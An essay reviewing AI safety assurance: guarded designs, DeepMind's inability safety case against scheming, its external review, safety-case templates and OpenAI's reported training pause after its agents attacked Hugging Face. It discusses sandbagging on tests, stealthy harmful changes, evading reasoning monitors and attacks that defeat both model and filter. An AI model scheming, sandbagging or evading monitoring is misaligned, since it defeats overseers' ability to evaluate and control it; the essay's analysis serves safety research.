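Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for guarded designs in general. Engineers have traditionally trusted a critical component only when they understood almost completely how it worked, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore prefer a "dependability perspective", in which engineers rely on guards and little or not at all on the model behaving well. In the alternative "trustworthiness perspective", engineers try to establish confidence in the model itself. Real systems can combine the two, with a capable learned guard monitoring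 the model and a simpler conventional guard monitoring both.

They support this preference with an argument about testing. If engineers are 95% confident that a conventional system has no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another 10n hours without failing is about 96%, even under the worst distribution consistent with that belief. If the engineers had started with no opinion, the probability would be 1/11, or about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest applying this argument repeatedly. A developer who needs confidence in 100,000 hours of operation during the first year might test for 10,000 hours, then use the first year's experience to support the second.

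But even without any tests, the 95% belief would have guaranteed a 95% chance of running that long, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this reasoning may not apply to systems with AI components, because traditional assurance does not work on them. They agree with Zhao's team on the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone can justify a strong prior for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby have the better case for large models, though the reasoning might well apply to a small network with a verified property.

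### When the guard needs to see or read

The main objection to guards is that many tasks have no simple one. To check whether a detector has missed a pedestrian, a guard would have to detect pedestrians itself, which is the problem the detector was built to solve. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and conclude that developers will need both perspectives. If the guard is also a learned model, nobody can credibly claim that it might be perfect, and the product of p and q no longer helps.

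Developers can sometimes make assurance easier by changing what the system has to do. A radar-based guard that brakes for any large object ahead does not have to recognise people, so its software could be much simpler. It would reduce collisions, but it would also brake for harmless objects and might not detect a child behind a parked van. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several different sensors and models, asking for explanations of the model's outputs, and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-understood parts.

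Another option, mentioned by Zhao and colleagues, is to let a large classifier make most decisions and hand over to a smaller, verified one when the large one's confidence is low. This depends on the large classifier having low confidence when it is wrong, but networks can be wrong with high confidence.

Language models have the same problem. Deciding whether a text would help someone make a weapon requires understanding it, so the filter is usually another model. The developer has to test the main model and the filter together, because an attacker will look for requests that defeat both. Multiplying their separate failure rates can therefore understate the risk. If the main model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000 and the filter misses 1% of dangerous answers, an attacker may still get dangerous answers to more than one request in 100,000.

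Simple guards are more useful when a language model acts through other software. A few lines of code can stop an agent from spending more than £100 a day, whatever the reason for the spending. Similar code can deny it permission to delete files or contact outside computers. These guards limit the damage an agent can do, but they cannot detect harmful actions within those limits.

### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

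Without a simple guard, a developer can try to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025 for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and applied to use inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its structure:

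1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind drew on published research and its own threat analysis to argue that both abilities are needed. To show that the model lacked one of them, it tested the model on tasks meant to represent each ability. The argument does not require showing that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder. The reviewers praise DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, listing some of the argument's weaknesses and publishing the tests.

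### What the external reviewers found missing

Six reviewers spent about four person-months in total on the case, with little input from DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, and Bloomfield was one of the reviewers. Unsurprisingly, then, they judged the case by the standards of traditional safety engineering, but most of their criticisms don't depend on accepting those standards.

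Several of the problems concern context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about a system in a given context, but this case left parts of the context unspecified. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory or safeguards, or whether internal use meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

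The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers responded with two accidents that caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

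The CrowdStrike example is a serious problem for the premise because it shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold. Both were honest mistakes, though, and a model trying to cause such a crash would probably have to make the harmful change look like an honest mistake. That would take some stealth, but not obviously as much as the most skilled humans have.

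The reviewers found the test results moderately good evidence that the model lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. One reason is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Suppose a model without one of the abilities would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would still fail 50% of the time, because of sandbagging or because the tasks suited it poorly. An assessor who started out 50% sure that the model lacked the ability would be only about 66% sure after seeing it fail. The reviewers declined to publish such numbers because the inputs would have been too subjective.

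They also wanted evidence about the development process and the organisation, which they say other safety-critical industries always require alongside product tests. And they asked how long the conclusion would remain valid, since developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack. Better planning, for example, makes a model more useful to customers and may also make it better at evading oversight. An inability argument therefore needs an expiry date or a test result that would invalidate it.

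It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. If it was research, some of the gaps are excusable. But DeepMind acknowledged doubts in the case without estimating the risk they left or giving a reason to accept it, so a decision-maker could not have relied on the case alone.

### What templates add

Templates with fields for the missing information can easily prevent some of these omissions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and four patterns for problems common with AI. The patterns cover abilities that developers discover only by testing, comparisons when nobody knows the right answer, updates to a model already in use, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

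The comparison pattern is useful for tasks such as assessing bids for a government contract, which is the paper's case study. Experts may disagree about the best bid, so the developer cannot easily calculate an error rate. Instead, the developer can argue that using the AI system adds no unacceptable risk compared with the existing process. This is weaker than claiming that the system is safe, because the existing process may be poor and nobody may have assessed it.

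Many organisations build products on a language model that another company controls and may change without notice. After such a change, a safety case for the old version no longer describes the product. In the update pattern, Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to current test results and monitoring, so that a change in the model prompts a review of the argument.

Templates do not make the evidence stronger, and they may even make a weak argument look complete. A template can require the developer to define severe harm and set a limit on acceptable risk, but it cannot establish whether 500 tests of stealth are enough.

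### Safety cases for training

A safety case written just before release comes too late if a model can cause harm while its developers are still training it. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI acted after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

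OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument for those capabilities, so it had to rely on safeguards. It described stricter security for the computing environments where Astra runs and wider monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The security measures resemble a conventional guard because they can restrict what the model reaches without anyone having to understand what it is doing. Monitoring is a weaker guard because a monitor has to interpret the reasoning, and the model may not write down everything that matters.

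Neither DeepMind's case nor OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training includes a limit on the probability of harm. Lee and colleagues' templates allow one, but developers have to supply and defend it. Of the approaches described here, only conservative Bayesian inference, Dong's reliability model and the guarded design produce a numerical claim about failure. All three need inputs that nobody has yet justified for a frontier language model.

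A training run is especially hard to describe by a failure rate because it happens only once. A developer could count each agent's session as a separate demand, but the sessions may not be independent. If all the agents run the same model, one situation could lead hundreds of them to misbehave together, and a calculation that assumes independence would badly underestimate the chance of such a joint failure.
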